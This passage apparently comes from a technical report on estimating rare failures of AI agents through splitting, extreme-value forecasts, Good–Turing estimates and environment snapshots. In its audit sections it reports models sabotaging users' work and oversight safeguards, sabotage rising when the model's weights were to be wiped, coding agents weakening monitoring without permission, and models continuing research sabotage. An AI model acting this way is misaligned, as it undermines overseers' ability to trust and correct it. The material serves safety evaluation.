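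Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence raises confidence, but not enough to establish extremely high reliability. They allowed that extremely reliable software may exist. American telephone switches had reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but people learned this only by using very many of them. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the British defence ministry, is more favourable to numerical estimates of software reliability. It accepts that the methods don't suit all software, but argues that where they do, they help people manage the risks of the whole system.

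Prior evidence can replace more of the testing when the target is modest. If a car maker could justify counting its simulations as 200 million failure-free miles, it would have to drive only 75 million of the 275 million. The dispute would then be about how many real miles each simulated mile should count as. OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, which is a reason to give simulated runs less weight unless someone has compared them with real ones.

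### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Jones and colleagues get more information from each request by measuring its probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than only recording whether a response shows that behaviour. Even if no response in a test is harmful, some requests may have a probability of one in a thousand and others one in a billion. The researchers track how the highest probability grows with the number of requests, and extrapolate to the number expected after release.

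The extrapolation relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises, once scores are near the top of the distribution. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

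In terms of the original probabilities, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest one in a hundred requests have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest one in a thousand have at least one in 10,000. The value of −ln p has then fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Repeating that step gives the forecast:

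| Share of requests | −ln p | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer could therefore expect a few requests in a million to produce the behaviour fairly often, even though a test of a thousand requests would probably include none of them.

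The main experiments used machine-generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest chance that any single request, among 10,000 to 90,000, would draw out a harmful response. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time. The researchers also used 1,000 requests to forecast the chance of at least one harmful response among up to 500,000, and those forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

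Most of these tests measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which a model can compute without generating whole responses. In a smaller check, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. They also gave a model many instructions and had it answer multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. None of the experiments involved long agent runs, and no forecast covered more than about a thousand times as many requests as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but generating enough requests to check this would have been too expensive.

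The forecast fails if requests after release differ from those in the test, for example because users adapt to the model. It can also fail if the test is too small to include the dangerous kind of request. A sample of 100 requests to the database agent has a 90 percent chance of containing none that mentions both databases. All 100 elicitation probabilities would then be zero, leaving no trend to extend. Because the line depends on only ten requests, a different sample can also give a noticeably different forecast.

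Measuring failure probabilities also takes a lot of computation when runs are long. A failure can happen through a huge number of trajectories, so the tester has to estimate each scenario's failure probability by running it repeatedly. Running a thousand scenarios 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, and most scenarios with a failure probability well below 1 percent would show no failures. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping requests that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

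### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

These run counts are all for failures that the tester has already defined. Looking for undefined failures is similar to counting species, and ecologists have a method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a survey has found many species only once, it has probably missed others. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to try to make software crash. The "species" can be any property of a test that the tester chooses, such as the part of the code it reaches.

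The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next test reveals a new species is

(number of species seen exactly once) / n

where n is the number of tests so far. Imagine setting aside each test in turn and asking whether its species appears among the others. The answer is no only for species seen once, so this fraction shows how often a test would have been a discovery. According to *STADS*, Alan Turing developed such estimators while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. If 10,000 agent runs contain five kinds of behaviour that occurred only once, the chance that the next run shows something new is about 0.05 percent.

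Because the first failure would be a new species, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the estimate as an upper bound on the probability of a failure when a test has found none. But it is only an estimate, and it equals zero whenever every observed species has appeared at least twice, even though others may remain unseen. It also depends on how species are defined. If every distinct trajectory counts as its own species, nearly all of them occur once and the estimate is close to 1. If the only species are "failed" and "did not fail", a test without failures gives an estimate of zero. The method also assumes that all tests come from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply directly when testers concentrate on whatever looks most promising.

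*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) measured how quickly two popular fuzzers made new discoveries in almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. It estimated the effect of adding machines by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines, which assumes that machines work together without any loss. By this estimate, 512 machines would find in under a minute as many vulnerabilities as one machine found in almost six hours. But finding each additional vulnerability within a fixed time required exponentially more machines. In some programs, new behaviour became even harder to find.

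Their explanation starts from the expected number of species found in n tests:

[1 − (1 − p(1))^n] + [1 − (1 − p(2))^n] + …

where p(i) is the probability that a test shows species i. Suppose an agent has kinds of failure with probabilities of one in a hundred, one in a thousand, one in ten thousand and so on. A hundred runs are enough to expect the first kind, but each further kind takes ten times as many runs as the one before. After a million runs, the tester will probably have seen the five most common kinds. The kinds rarer than one in a million then have a combined probability of only about one in nine million per run, so they matter mainly if the harm is severe or the agent runs extremely often.

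Nobody has established that failures of AI agents are spread out in this way, but some do seem to be much rarer than others. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce four kinds of misbehaviour from an earlier incident. One model invented scenarios and simulated the environment, a second carried out the tasks, and a third judged the result. All four kinds occurred, but some took far more trials than others. The first model also had a description of the behaviour it was supposed to elicit, which a tester looking for unknown failures would not have.

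### False alarms set a floor

With a judge that wrongly flags one safe run in a thousand, a test of three million runs for a one-in-a-million failure produces about three real failures and 3,000 false alarms. In general, the share of runs that a judge flags is

p × s + (1 − p) × f

where s is the share of real failures it catches and f is the share of safe runs it flags by mistake. As p falls, the flagged share approaches f and stops falling.

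Subtracting the false alarms works only if the tester knows f precisely. To measure a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand to within one in a million, the tester would have to judge about a billion runs known to be safe. Examining the 3,000 flagged runs again, with a more careful judge or by hand, takes much less work. If the second judge wrongly confirms one in a thousand of the false alarms, about three remain alongside the three real failures. That assumes the two judges err independently, but they may well make mistakes on the same runs, just as programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs.

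A clean result is weaker evidence if the judge misses failures. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the upper bound after n clean runs rises from 3/n to 6/n. The tester also has to estimate s, often from a few known failures. A judge that catches all ten known failures might still miss up to 26 percent of similar ones, at 95 percent confidence, and it might do worse on failures unlike those ten. A script that checks the outcome is preferable where possible. For the database agent, comparing the live database before and after each run would detect deleted records with almost no false alarms.

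### Why current audits can manage with small budgets

Many current audits look for behaviour that is far more common than one in a million. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tested whether Google DeepMind's Gemini models would sabotage their users' work or the safeguards meant to oversee them. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated runs across 17 scenarios that gave them an incentive to do so. At 2.5 percent, a tester can expect one failure per 40 runs and needs about 120 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Estimating the rate with a relative error of 10 percent takes 4,000 runs. At that rate, a judge with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would flag about 25 real failures for each false alarm.

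These rates depend heavily on the scenario. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about the research, the rate rose to as much as 8 percent when the model running the simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour instead of only observing. In one scenario, a Gemini model summarised a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. The sabotage rate was 6.2 percent when the scenario included a sentence about wiping the model's weights, and 0.2 percent when it didn't. Two hundred runs of each version would be enough to notice that difference, because we would expect about 12 failures with the sentence and fewer than one without it. But showing that the lower rate is no more than 0.2 percent would take 1,500 runs without a failure.

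Lindner and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates tended to fall close to zero in more realistic environments with fewer nudges. The audit therefore needed few runs partly because its scenarios made misbehaviour likely, and measuring the remaining risk in realistic use would take the much larger numbers of runs given above. The small number of scenarios also limits what the audit can show. Even if a model had behaved perfectly in 17 randomly chosen scenarios, up to 16 percent of similar scenarios could still be dangerous. The 17 in *Gram* were not a random sample of real tasks, so the observed rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

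Records of real use avoid that problem when the behaviour is common enough. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that a judge found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 percent of 4,990 real coding transcripts. That is about 95 cases, enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of about 10 percent if the transcripts are independent. But if the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless transcripts, about half of those 95 cases would be false alarms.

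Testers can also make failures more common by starting in the middle of a run. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no unprompted sabotage of research by any of the Claude models it tested. It then had the models continue runs in which earlier actions had begun to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, and the other models did so in 0 to 4 percent. At 7 percent, a few dozen continuations are usually enough to see an example. But to calculate how often sabotage would happen in whole runs, a tester would also need to know how often runs reach such a point on their own.

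## When does restarting from an intermediate state make rare failures cheaper to find?

A lock with six dials of ten positions each opens only when all six are right. Someone who guesses at random needs a million attempts on average. If each dial clicks and stays put once it reaches the right position, they need ten guesses per dial on average, or 60 in all.

The reduction in attempts depends on the click as well as on holding the dials in place. Without the click, a person could save the lock's state after each setting of the first dial, but couldn't tell which of the ten saved states was right. Following up all of them would still take a million final attempts. Saving would only avoid repeating the early choices, which cuts the number of dial settings from six million to about 1.1 million. If the lock clicked only after every third correct dial, opening it would take about 2,000 attempts,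 1,000 for each set of three dials.

A rare failure can require an agent to take several particular steps in sequence. The tester can't choose those steps because the model samples its own actions, so an agent that has taken the first three steps towards a failure may not repeat them in a new run. If the agent and its environment can be copied, the tester can save a snapshot after the third step and continue from there as often as necessary.

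### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Suppose every failing run of the database agent first opens the configuration file, then connects to the live database, and then deletes records. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(failure) = P(file opened) × P(connected | file opened) × P(deleted | connected)

Multilevel splitting uses a progress score to divide the path to a failure into levels. The tester starts n runs, measures the share that reach the first level, and saves their states there. The tester then continues n copies of those states, measures the share that reach the second level, and so on. The estimated probability of failure is the product of these shares, each of which can be fairly large even if the product is tiny.

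Suppose a run must pass six levels to reach a failure, and one in ten of the runs that reach each level pass it, so the failure has a probability of one in a million. If the pass rate p at each level is estimated from n independent runs, the estimate has a relative variance of (1 − p)/(np), which is 9/n for p = 0.1. The relative variances of independent estimates approximately add when the estimates are multiplied, so the estimated failure probability has a relative variance of 54/n. A relative error of 10 percent, or a relative variance of 0.01, requires 5,400 partial runs per level, or 32,400 in total. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 100 million complete runs for the same precision.

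The number of levels matters less than having some:

| Levels | Chance of passing each level | Partial runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 89,100 |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | 32,400 |
| 12 | about 1 in 3 | 31,100 |
| 20 | about 1 in 2 | 39,800 |

A partial run lasts until it reaches the next level or the task ends, so it can be nearly as long as a complete one. Even if all 32,400 runs used the maximum of 100,000 tokens, they would total about 3 billion tokens, compared with 10 trillion for naive Monte Carlo.

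### What the figure of 32,400 takes for granted

The calculation makes several assumptions that real tests violate to some degree:

- The tester knows a progress score whose levels each let through one run in ten.
- Every failing run passes through every level, so none jumps straight from an ordinary state to the failure.
- The 5,400 starting states at each level are independent. In practice, about 540 runs reach a level and the tester copies each of them about ten times.
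- Copies of the same state continue independently of one another, with fresh randomness in the model and the environment.
- Saving and restoring states costs nothing, and the judge makes no mistakes.

With adaptive multilevel splitting, the tester doesn't have to choose the levels in advance. The method runs a fixed number of copies, repeatedly discards those with the lowest scores, and replaces them with new copies that branch from better ones. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) that the resulting estimate is unbiased (correct on average) however many copies the tester discards each time. Their proof assumes that each replacement is an exact, independent draw from the runs above the current level. Under that assumption, about 1,400 copies and 19,000 replacements would give a 10 percent error for a one-in-a-million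 event.

The ideal progress score is the probability that a run in a given state will go on to fail. *Analysis of the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting method* (2017), which applies splitting to a molecule that changes shape, notes that this score gives the estimate the smallest variance. Testers don't have this score, because its value at the start of a run is the failure probability they are trying to estimate. They use a rough substitute and hope that it ranks states in about the right order.

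### Weighted Ensemble for language models

The method that Liu and colleagues published in 2026, Weighted Ensemble, comes from physical simulation. It splits a language model's response while the model is still writing it. The algorithm starts with N empty responses, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats four operations at fixed checkpoints:

1. **Extend.** The model continues every partial response up to the next checkpoint, with its ordinary probabilities.
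2. **Group.** The algorithm sorts the partial responses into groups that should have similar chances of ending in a failure.
3. **Copy or merge.** Each group gets about the same number of places. The algorithm fills them by drawing from the group's members at random, in proportion to their weights, so a small group gains copies and a large one loses members.
4. **Reweight.** The members of each group share the group's total weight equally.

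At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the responses that count as failures.

The same procedure would work for runs of the database agent. Suppose that 2 runs out of 100 have connected to the live database by the first checkpoint, that connected runs delete data 10 percent of the time, and that the others never do. Each group gets 50 places, so the 50 unconnected runs weigh 0.0196 each and the 50 connected runs weigh 0.0004 each. If five of the connected runs delete data, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Without copying, 100 runs would have an 82 percent chance of showing no failure.

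### Why the grouping affects precision but not the average

To see why the estimate is unbiased, give each partial response a value equal to its true chance of ending in a failure, and add up weight times value over all of them. At the start, this sum is the failure probability p. Extending a response can raise or lower its value but leaves it unchanged on average, because the chance of failure now is the average of the chances after the next few tokens. Copying also leaves the expected sum unchanged. A response with twice the weight is twice as likely to fill each place, so the new members' average value is expected to equal the old members' weighted average, and the group's total weight stays the same. The expected sum is therefore still p at the end, when every value is 0 or 1. This holds however the algorithm forms the groups, so even random groups give an unbiased estimate.

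The variance does depend on the groups. For large N, Liu and colleagues show that it is approximately

(1/N) × sum over checkpoints and groups of (π² / α) × H

Here π is the probability that an ordinary response belongs to the group, α is the share of places the group receives, and H measures how much the chance of failure at the next checkpoint varies among the group's responses. At the start there is one group, with π = α = 1.

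In the database example, uncertainty about how many runs will connect gives a starting term of 0.000196. The connected group adds 0.02² / 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.000072, and the unconnected group adds nothing because its runs never fail. The total variance is 0.000268, compared with 0.001996 for naive Monte Carlo, so splitting once is as precise as using 7.4 times as many ordinary runs. Most of the remaining variance comes from the first stage, which copying doesn't reduce.

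Uninformative groups can increase the variance. If the algorithm divides equally risky responses into groups of 90 and 10 percent and gives each group half of the places, that checkpoint's contribution to the variance rises by 64 percent, because half of the places go to a tenth of the responses. Adding more groups doesn't always help either. With equal places per group, doubling the number of groups reduces the variance only if it more than halves the sum of π² × H.

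### How much Weighted Ensemble saved

In the first experiment, a model with 33 million parameters continued children's stories for 20 tokens, and a classifier labeled each continuation as toxic or not. Liu and colleagues ran 14,336 partial responses at a time, regrouped them every four tokens, and repeated each test 40 times. For one story opening, about 1.24 continuations in 100,000 were toxic. The gain in the table is the number of ordinary samples that one Weighted Ensemble sample replaces.

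| How the algorithm formed groups | Average estimate per 100,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's internal state averaged over all tokens so far, then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.16 |
| Internal state at the latest token from two layers, then toxicity score | 1.25 | 2.02 |
| Internal state at the latest token from one layer, then toxicity score | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 0.38 |
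| At random | 2.14 | 0.18 |

Using the toxicity score alone made the method less efficient than naive Monte Carlo, probably because the first few words of a story reveal little about whether it will turn toxic. Across four story openings, random groups were always less efficient than naive Monte Carlo, with gains between 0.15 and 0.33, and the score alone was less efficient on two. Selected groupings based on internal states were more efficient on all four, with gains above 1.

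A twofold gain is far below the several-hundredfold gain that ideal splitting would give at this probability. Even with the best grouping, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2 per 100,000 across the 40 repetitions, which is more than the probability itself. The reference value also has a relative error of about 28 percent, because it comes from about a million ordinary samples that contained about 13 toxic continuations. The small differences between the first three averages in the table therefore mean little.

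The second experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct harmful requests from an existing benchmark and sampled responses of 256 tokens. In three categories reported for Llama, the failure probabilities were 2.6, 3.8 and 0.25 percent, which naive Monte Carlo can measure fairly easily. Judging by the spread over five repetitions, Weighted Ensemble was about as precise as 1,024 ordinary samples would have been in the first category, less precise in the second and more precise in the third. Five repetitions are too few to settle the comparison, but there is no general gain in these results.

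If the definition of failure changes after the test, a tester using this method can judge the same weighted responses again under the new definition, because the model always writes with its ordinary probabilities. For another story opening, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which made failures about 6.6 times as common. The estimates based on internal states stayed within about 2 percent of the reference, while two methods that had learned to steer the model towards failures under the original definition gave estimates about 60 percent too low.

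### Splitting over inputs instead of partial runs

Subset simulation, which structural engineers have used for more than two decades, multiplies conditional probabilities in the same way but starts every run from the beginning. It takes the inputs that scored highest, changes each slightly at random, and keeps only the changed inputs that still score above the current level. An acceptance rule keeps these inputs distributed like ordinary inputs above that level. The tester needs no snapshots, but also saves no computation on the early part of a run.

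Eshra and colleagues applied this method to prompts, looking for excessively long or repetitive responses and using length or repetition as the progress score. Such behaviour comes in degrees, so a 2,000-token response can be a step towards an 8,000-token one. They tested ten open models for both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length, with as few as 200 evaluations. That is enough to find severe cases but not to estimate their probability precisely. Even in the ideal case, two levels, each passed with probability one in ten and given 100 evaluations, would leave a relative error of 42 percent.

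Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied adaptive splitting to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice across random inputs, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured progress by the gap between that token's score and the highest score of any other token. The method often did better than earlier ones on models with one, two and four layers, where searches over actual text frequently returned an estimate of zero. However, the altered activations follow a distribution fitted to real ones, so the estimate is biased where that distribution fits the extremes poorly. Another method, which tends to overestimate, did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, as someone deciding on a release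 might.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn the progress score from labelled examples of failures and ordinary cases. On a classifier of handwritten digits, their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of subset simulation with a conventional score. They then estimated how often users would get a chatbot to break its safety rules, given the fraction of users who were trying. The scores came from the internal states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies unsafe content. When at least one user in a thousand was adversarial, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 percent on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28 percent.

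Their chatbot estimates also need a correction, because a high score is not the same as a real violation:

P(violation) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that score highly. Measuring recall requires a representative set of known violations, which a tester looking for an unseen failure doesn't have.

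The method's guarantee limits overestimates, but a limit on underestimates would be more useful for a release decision. If the estimates at each level are not too high on average, the running estimate has at most a 5 percent chance of ever exceeding the corresponding true probability by a factor of 20. A tester could still report a probability of one in a billion for a failure that occurs once in a million runs.

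### Failures without warning, misleading scores and shared ancestors

Splitting can't make a failure more likely if nothing earlier in the run affects its probability. Suppose the agent deletes the database at its hundredth step with a probability of one in a million, whatever happened in the first 99 steps. No prefix is then more dangerous than any other, and the tester needs about a million attempts at the hundredth step to expect one failure. Reusing a saved prefix would avoid repeating the first 99 steps, which could reduce the computation per attempt by up to a factor of a hundred.

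A misleading score is worse, because the results can look consistent while missing much of the risk. Suppose the database agent can delete data in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million per run. The first involves a connection that raises the score. In the second, the agent runs a harmless-looking clean-up script, and the score stays low until the end. The tester again gives 50 places to the low-scoring group, each with a weight of 0.0196. Nearly every test detects only the first way and gives an estimate of about one in a million, half the true value. In about one test in 20,000, the script deletes data in one of the low-scoring runs, and that run's weight raises the estimate to about 2 percent. The estimate is correct on average over all tests, but a tester who runs only ten will almost certainly miss the second way.

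Physicists have studied this problem in simple simulations. In *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), the ideal score kept the variance close to its theoretical minimum, but with poorer scores, the results could settle on a value that looked biased even with very many copies. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) simulated a particle moving between two places through either of two channels. With one score, copies got trapped in a dip in the upper channel, and in one test only 6 of the 20 final copies reached the destination.

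With another score, all 20 final copies in one test descended from just two of the original ones. Because the 20 copies shared most of their history, they were much weaker evidence than 20 independent runs, and the estimate would be skewed if those two ancestors were unusual.

The usual measure of effective sample size corrects for unequal weights but ignores shared ancestors. In Liu and colleagues' story experiment, it was about 750 toxic continuations both for the best grouping and for the toxicity score alone. With 750 independent examples, the relative error would be about 4 percent, but the estimates made with the score alone had a standard deviation 2.6 times their average. A tester should therefore record which original run each failure descends from and repeat the whole procedure several times from new starting runs.

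### From single responses to agents

These language-model experiments used much shorter sequences than an agent run. Liu and colleagues split single responses of at most 256 tokens, Eshra and colleagues varied single prompts, and Parulekar and Liu studied a single next token. *SCARCE* comes closest to a conversation, since it estimates a probability for each of five successive turns. However, it works on internal states instead of continuing copies of a conversation. Nobody appears to have published a test of splitting on an agent that uses tools over many steps.

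In principle, agents could suit the method better than stories do, because their environments contain clear signs of progress. A script can check whether the live database is connected, but it is hard to predict a story's ending from its first words. The failure described earlier needs two events, a connection and then a destructive command, each with a probability of 0.001 per step. Over 20 steps, about 2 percent of runs connect, and just under 1 percent of those go on to fail. With ideal splitting at the moment of connection, estimating the failure rate with a 10 percent error takes about 31,000 partial runs instead of 533,000 complete ones.

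This saving is possible only if the tester already knows that the connection matters and copies the database, open connections and anything else the agent has changed. If two restarted runs write to the same database, one can delete records that the other is about to count, so the runs are no longer independent.

### Go-Explore and the theory of resets

A tester who only wants an example of a failure doesn't need weights, and can restart from whichever states look promising. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced such an algorithm for video games in which a player must do many things right before scoring any points. The algorithm keeps an archive of states it has visited, returns to one of them, explores from there at random, and adds any new kinds of state it finds, along with how to reach them.

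*First return, then explore* (2020) describes two problems that this method avoids. An ordinary learning algorithm can lose track of a promising area before fully exploring it (detachment). It can also fail to get back there because it keeps trying random actions on the way (derailment). The archive prevents detachment, and returning before exploring prevents derailment.

Most games have too many states to store individually, so the algorithm groups similar states into cells and counts a state as new only if its cell is new. The choice of cells matters as much as the choice of progress score does in splitting. The archive would grow to more than a million entries if every wrong setting of the six-dial lock had its own cell, but would hold little besides the correct path if all wrong settings shared one. For the database agent, a cell might record which files the agent has read and which connections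 are open, but not the exact wording of its messages.

Go-Explore is designed to visit unusual states more often than an ordinary run would, but it doesn't record how much more often. The number of failures it finds therefore doesn't show how likely those failures are in ordinary runs.

*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) cites several proofs that returning to earlier states makes efficient learning possible in settings where nobody had proved it possible for algorithms that always start from the beginning. Those algorithms might still learn efficiently there. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier methods had made little use of resets outside problems with a simple linear structure. It names choosing which states to revisit as perhaps the greatest difficulty.

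These results concern an algorithm that chooses its own actions to learn good behaviour. In a predictable environment, it can often return to a state by repeating the same actions. A tester who wants to know what the agent does by itself can't dictate its actions, so a saved state is more useful to the tester than to the learning algorithm.

### Starting from a state chosen by hand

Instead of waiting for a run to reach a dangerous state, a tester can construct one, for example by opening a connection to the live database before the agent starts work. This gives the probability of failure from that state. The overall probability is

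P(failure) = P(reaching the state) × P(failure | state) + P(failure without reaching it)

In UK AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at a rate of 7 percent. This rate is P(failure | state), the probability of failure once a run has reached a given state. If one run in 100 reached such a state on its own, this would add 7 failures per 10,000 runs, and if one in 100,000 did, it would add 7 per 10 million.

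Measuring separately how often the agent reaches a dangerous state and how often it fails from there can still save work. Suppose none of 3,000 ordinary runs reaches the state. We can then be 95 percent confident that at most one run in 1,000 does. If the agent fails in 7 percent of runs from that state, failures that pass through it occur in at most 7 runs per 100,000. Ordinary testing would take about 43,000 runs without a failure to establish the same limit. The calculation treats the 7 percent as exact and doesn't cover failures that occur without reaching the state.

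Restarting from a constructed state also assumes that the state resembles those the agent would reach by itself. An agent that connects to the live database by mistake may have a note in its context that wrongly identifies it as the test copy. If the tester opens the connection but leaves out the note, the agent may be more likely to notice that the database is live. A prefix written by hand or by another model can therefore give the wrong conditional probability of failure, even if the environment is in the right state.

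### Continuing recorded conversations

Prefixes recorded from real use avoid much of this problem because they already occur in roughly their natural proportions. Williams and colleagues have the new model write only the next response after each recorded prefix. If the prefixes are a random sample, this kind of test estimates the rate of misbehaviour per response directly, without multiplying by the probability of reaching each prefix. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 got the direction of change right 92 percent of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

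OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* gives another reason to use real conversations. Models increasingly recognise artificial tests, and this can change how they behave.

However, the recorded prefixes come from the older model. If a new model connects to live databases twice as often, the old records contain half as many prefixes with a live connection as they should. The forecast deletion rate would then be half the true rate, even if the new model's response to every prefix were realistic. Testers who generate only one response per prefix also can't see a failure that develops over the next ten steps. To look for one, they would have to continue the run with simulated users and tools, and errors in the simulation could build up.

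The results also depend on where the conversations come from. OpenAI examined whether outside researchers could use WildChat, a public collection of chats, in place of private records. People chose to share these chats, so sensitive uses may be missing, and people's use of AI has changed since the chats were collected. Regenerating responses from WildChat may therefore miss some failures or misestimate the rates of others.

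## Can an agent and its environment be saved, copied and replayed?

Splitting works only if a tester can stop an agent in the middle of a run, copy it along with everything it has changed, and let the copies continue separately. Engineers use the word "replay" for three different operations:

- **Playback** feeds the recorded outputs of the model and the tools back through the harness. The model generates nothing, so the run unfolds as it did before.
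- **Fresh sampling** restores a saved state and lets the model draw new tokens from there.
- **Regeneration** runs the model again and tries to obtain exactly the same tokens.

Engineers can do most debugging by playing back a recorded run. For example, they can step through the run in which the database agent deleted live data and look for a fault in the harness without querying the model.

When a tester splits a run, each copy must sample its tokens independently, with the same probabilities the original run would have followed from that point. If every copy continued identically, a hundred would give the tester no more information than one.

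Confirming a witness can take more than one operation. Playing the recorded commands back in a restored environment shows whether they delete the data or the judge made a mistake, but not whether the model would issue them again. Regeneration can show that the model produced them. Fresh sampling from just before the failure can reproduce it if the failure is fairly likely from that point. If the last step had a one-in-a-million chance, fresh sampling will almost certainly not repeat it, even though the original failure was real.

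### What a complete snapshot contains

| Part of the state | What can go wrong if the snapshot leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Context: instructions, tool descriptions, messages | The model responds to a different prompt |
| Hidden reasoning | The model loses plans that it never wrote in a message |
| Stored memory, such as notes from earlier sessions | The agent forgets or relearns facts |
| Files | The agent finds edits it has not made yet, or misses edits it has made |
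| Running processes | Open connections and background jobs disappear |
| Clocks and random-number generators | Logins expire, or copies of a program draw the same "random" numbers |
| Remote services | Records have already changed when the copy starts |

When a tester restores a saved environment, the files and running processes must come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only the files are restored, a running program may still hold in memory contents that are no longer on the disk. If only the program is restored, it may work on files that have changed since it was saved. Some coding agents reset their files with the version-control tool Git, which does not restore running programs.

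### The cost of continuing from a shared prefix

A language model's KV cache stores intermediate results for every token the model has read or written, and the model uses them to compute each new token. Copies that continue from the same prefix can share these results, so the server computes them only once.

The saving depends on how much cheaper it is to read a token than to write one. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, put the difference at a factor of 10 to 100, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but must write them one at a time. Suppose the factor is 50 and the prefix has 100,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 20,000. The tester wants 100 continuations of 1,000 tokens each. Measured in the cost of writing one token, the totals are:

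| Method | Cost of 100 continuations |
|---|---|
| Run the agent again from the start each time | 2,260,000 |
| Send the saved text to the model each time | 300,000 |
| Read the saved text once and share the cache | 102,000 |

Branching with a shared cache therefore takes about a third as much computation as resending the text. The example doesn't account for the extra computation each token needs in a long context.

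### Copying files and running programs

Saving an agent's environment used to take about as long as one of the agent's steps. DeltaBox reduces this time to milliseconds by storing only what has changed. In tree searches on software-repair tasks, one step changed about 12 percent of the agent's process memory and 0.005 percent of its files.

To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the file-system layer the agent has been writing to and puts an empty one on top. It restores them by selecting an earlier stack of layers. To save the running program, it makes a frozen duplicate that shares the original's memory until one of them changes something. It does this while the agent is waiting for the model's next response, so the agent loses no time.

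Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with two existing systems that save a whole virtual machine:

| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |

Copying the files back and repeating all the earlier commands took 14.2 seconds. The ideal splitting example needed 5,400 partial runs at each level. Restoring that many copies one after another would take 10 seconds with DeltaBox, 38 minutes with E2B and 21 hours by repeating commands. In the tree searches, saving and restoring took 42 to 46 percent of the total time with the two older systems and 1 to 2 percent with DeltaBox.

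DeltaBox gives up some isolation for this speed. It runs many copies inside one virtual machine, where they share the operating system's kernel, the network connection and all files outside the task's own folder. A change one copy makes to a shared file can affect the others.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies a running container's processes, memory, files and internal network connections without administrator rights. In tests on chip-design programs that hold gigabytes of data in memory, copying a session took 1.03 seconds instead of 86.5 for one design, and 3.01 instead of 185.7 for a larger one. The copies share memory until they change it, so six sessions of the smaller design needed 7.5 gigabytes instead of 25.1 just after copying, and 12.2 instead of 27.9 once each had done some work of its own. These tests repeated fixed commands without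 a language model, so a whole agent run would speed up less if the model takes up most of the time.

### Payments, messages and remote databases

A snapshot covers only what the tester controls. Once an agent has sent an email or made a payment, restoring its files doesn't undo it. Splitting makes this worse, since 5,000 copies that continue from just before a payment could each make that payment. DeltaBox can repeat harmless requests such as downloads after a restore, but it leaves changes on remote services in place.

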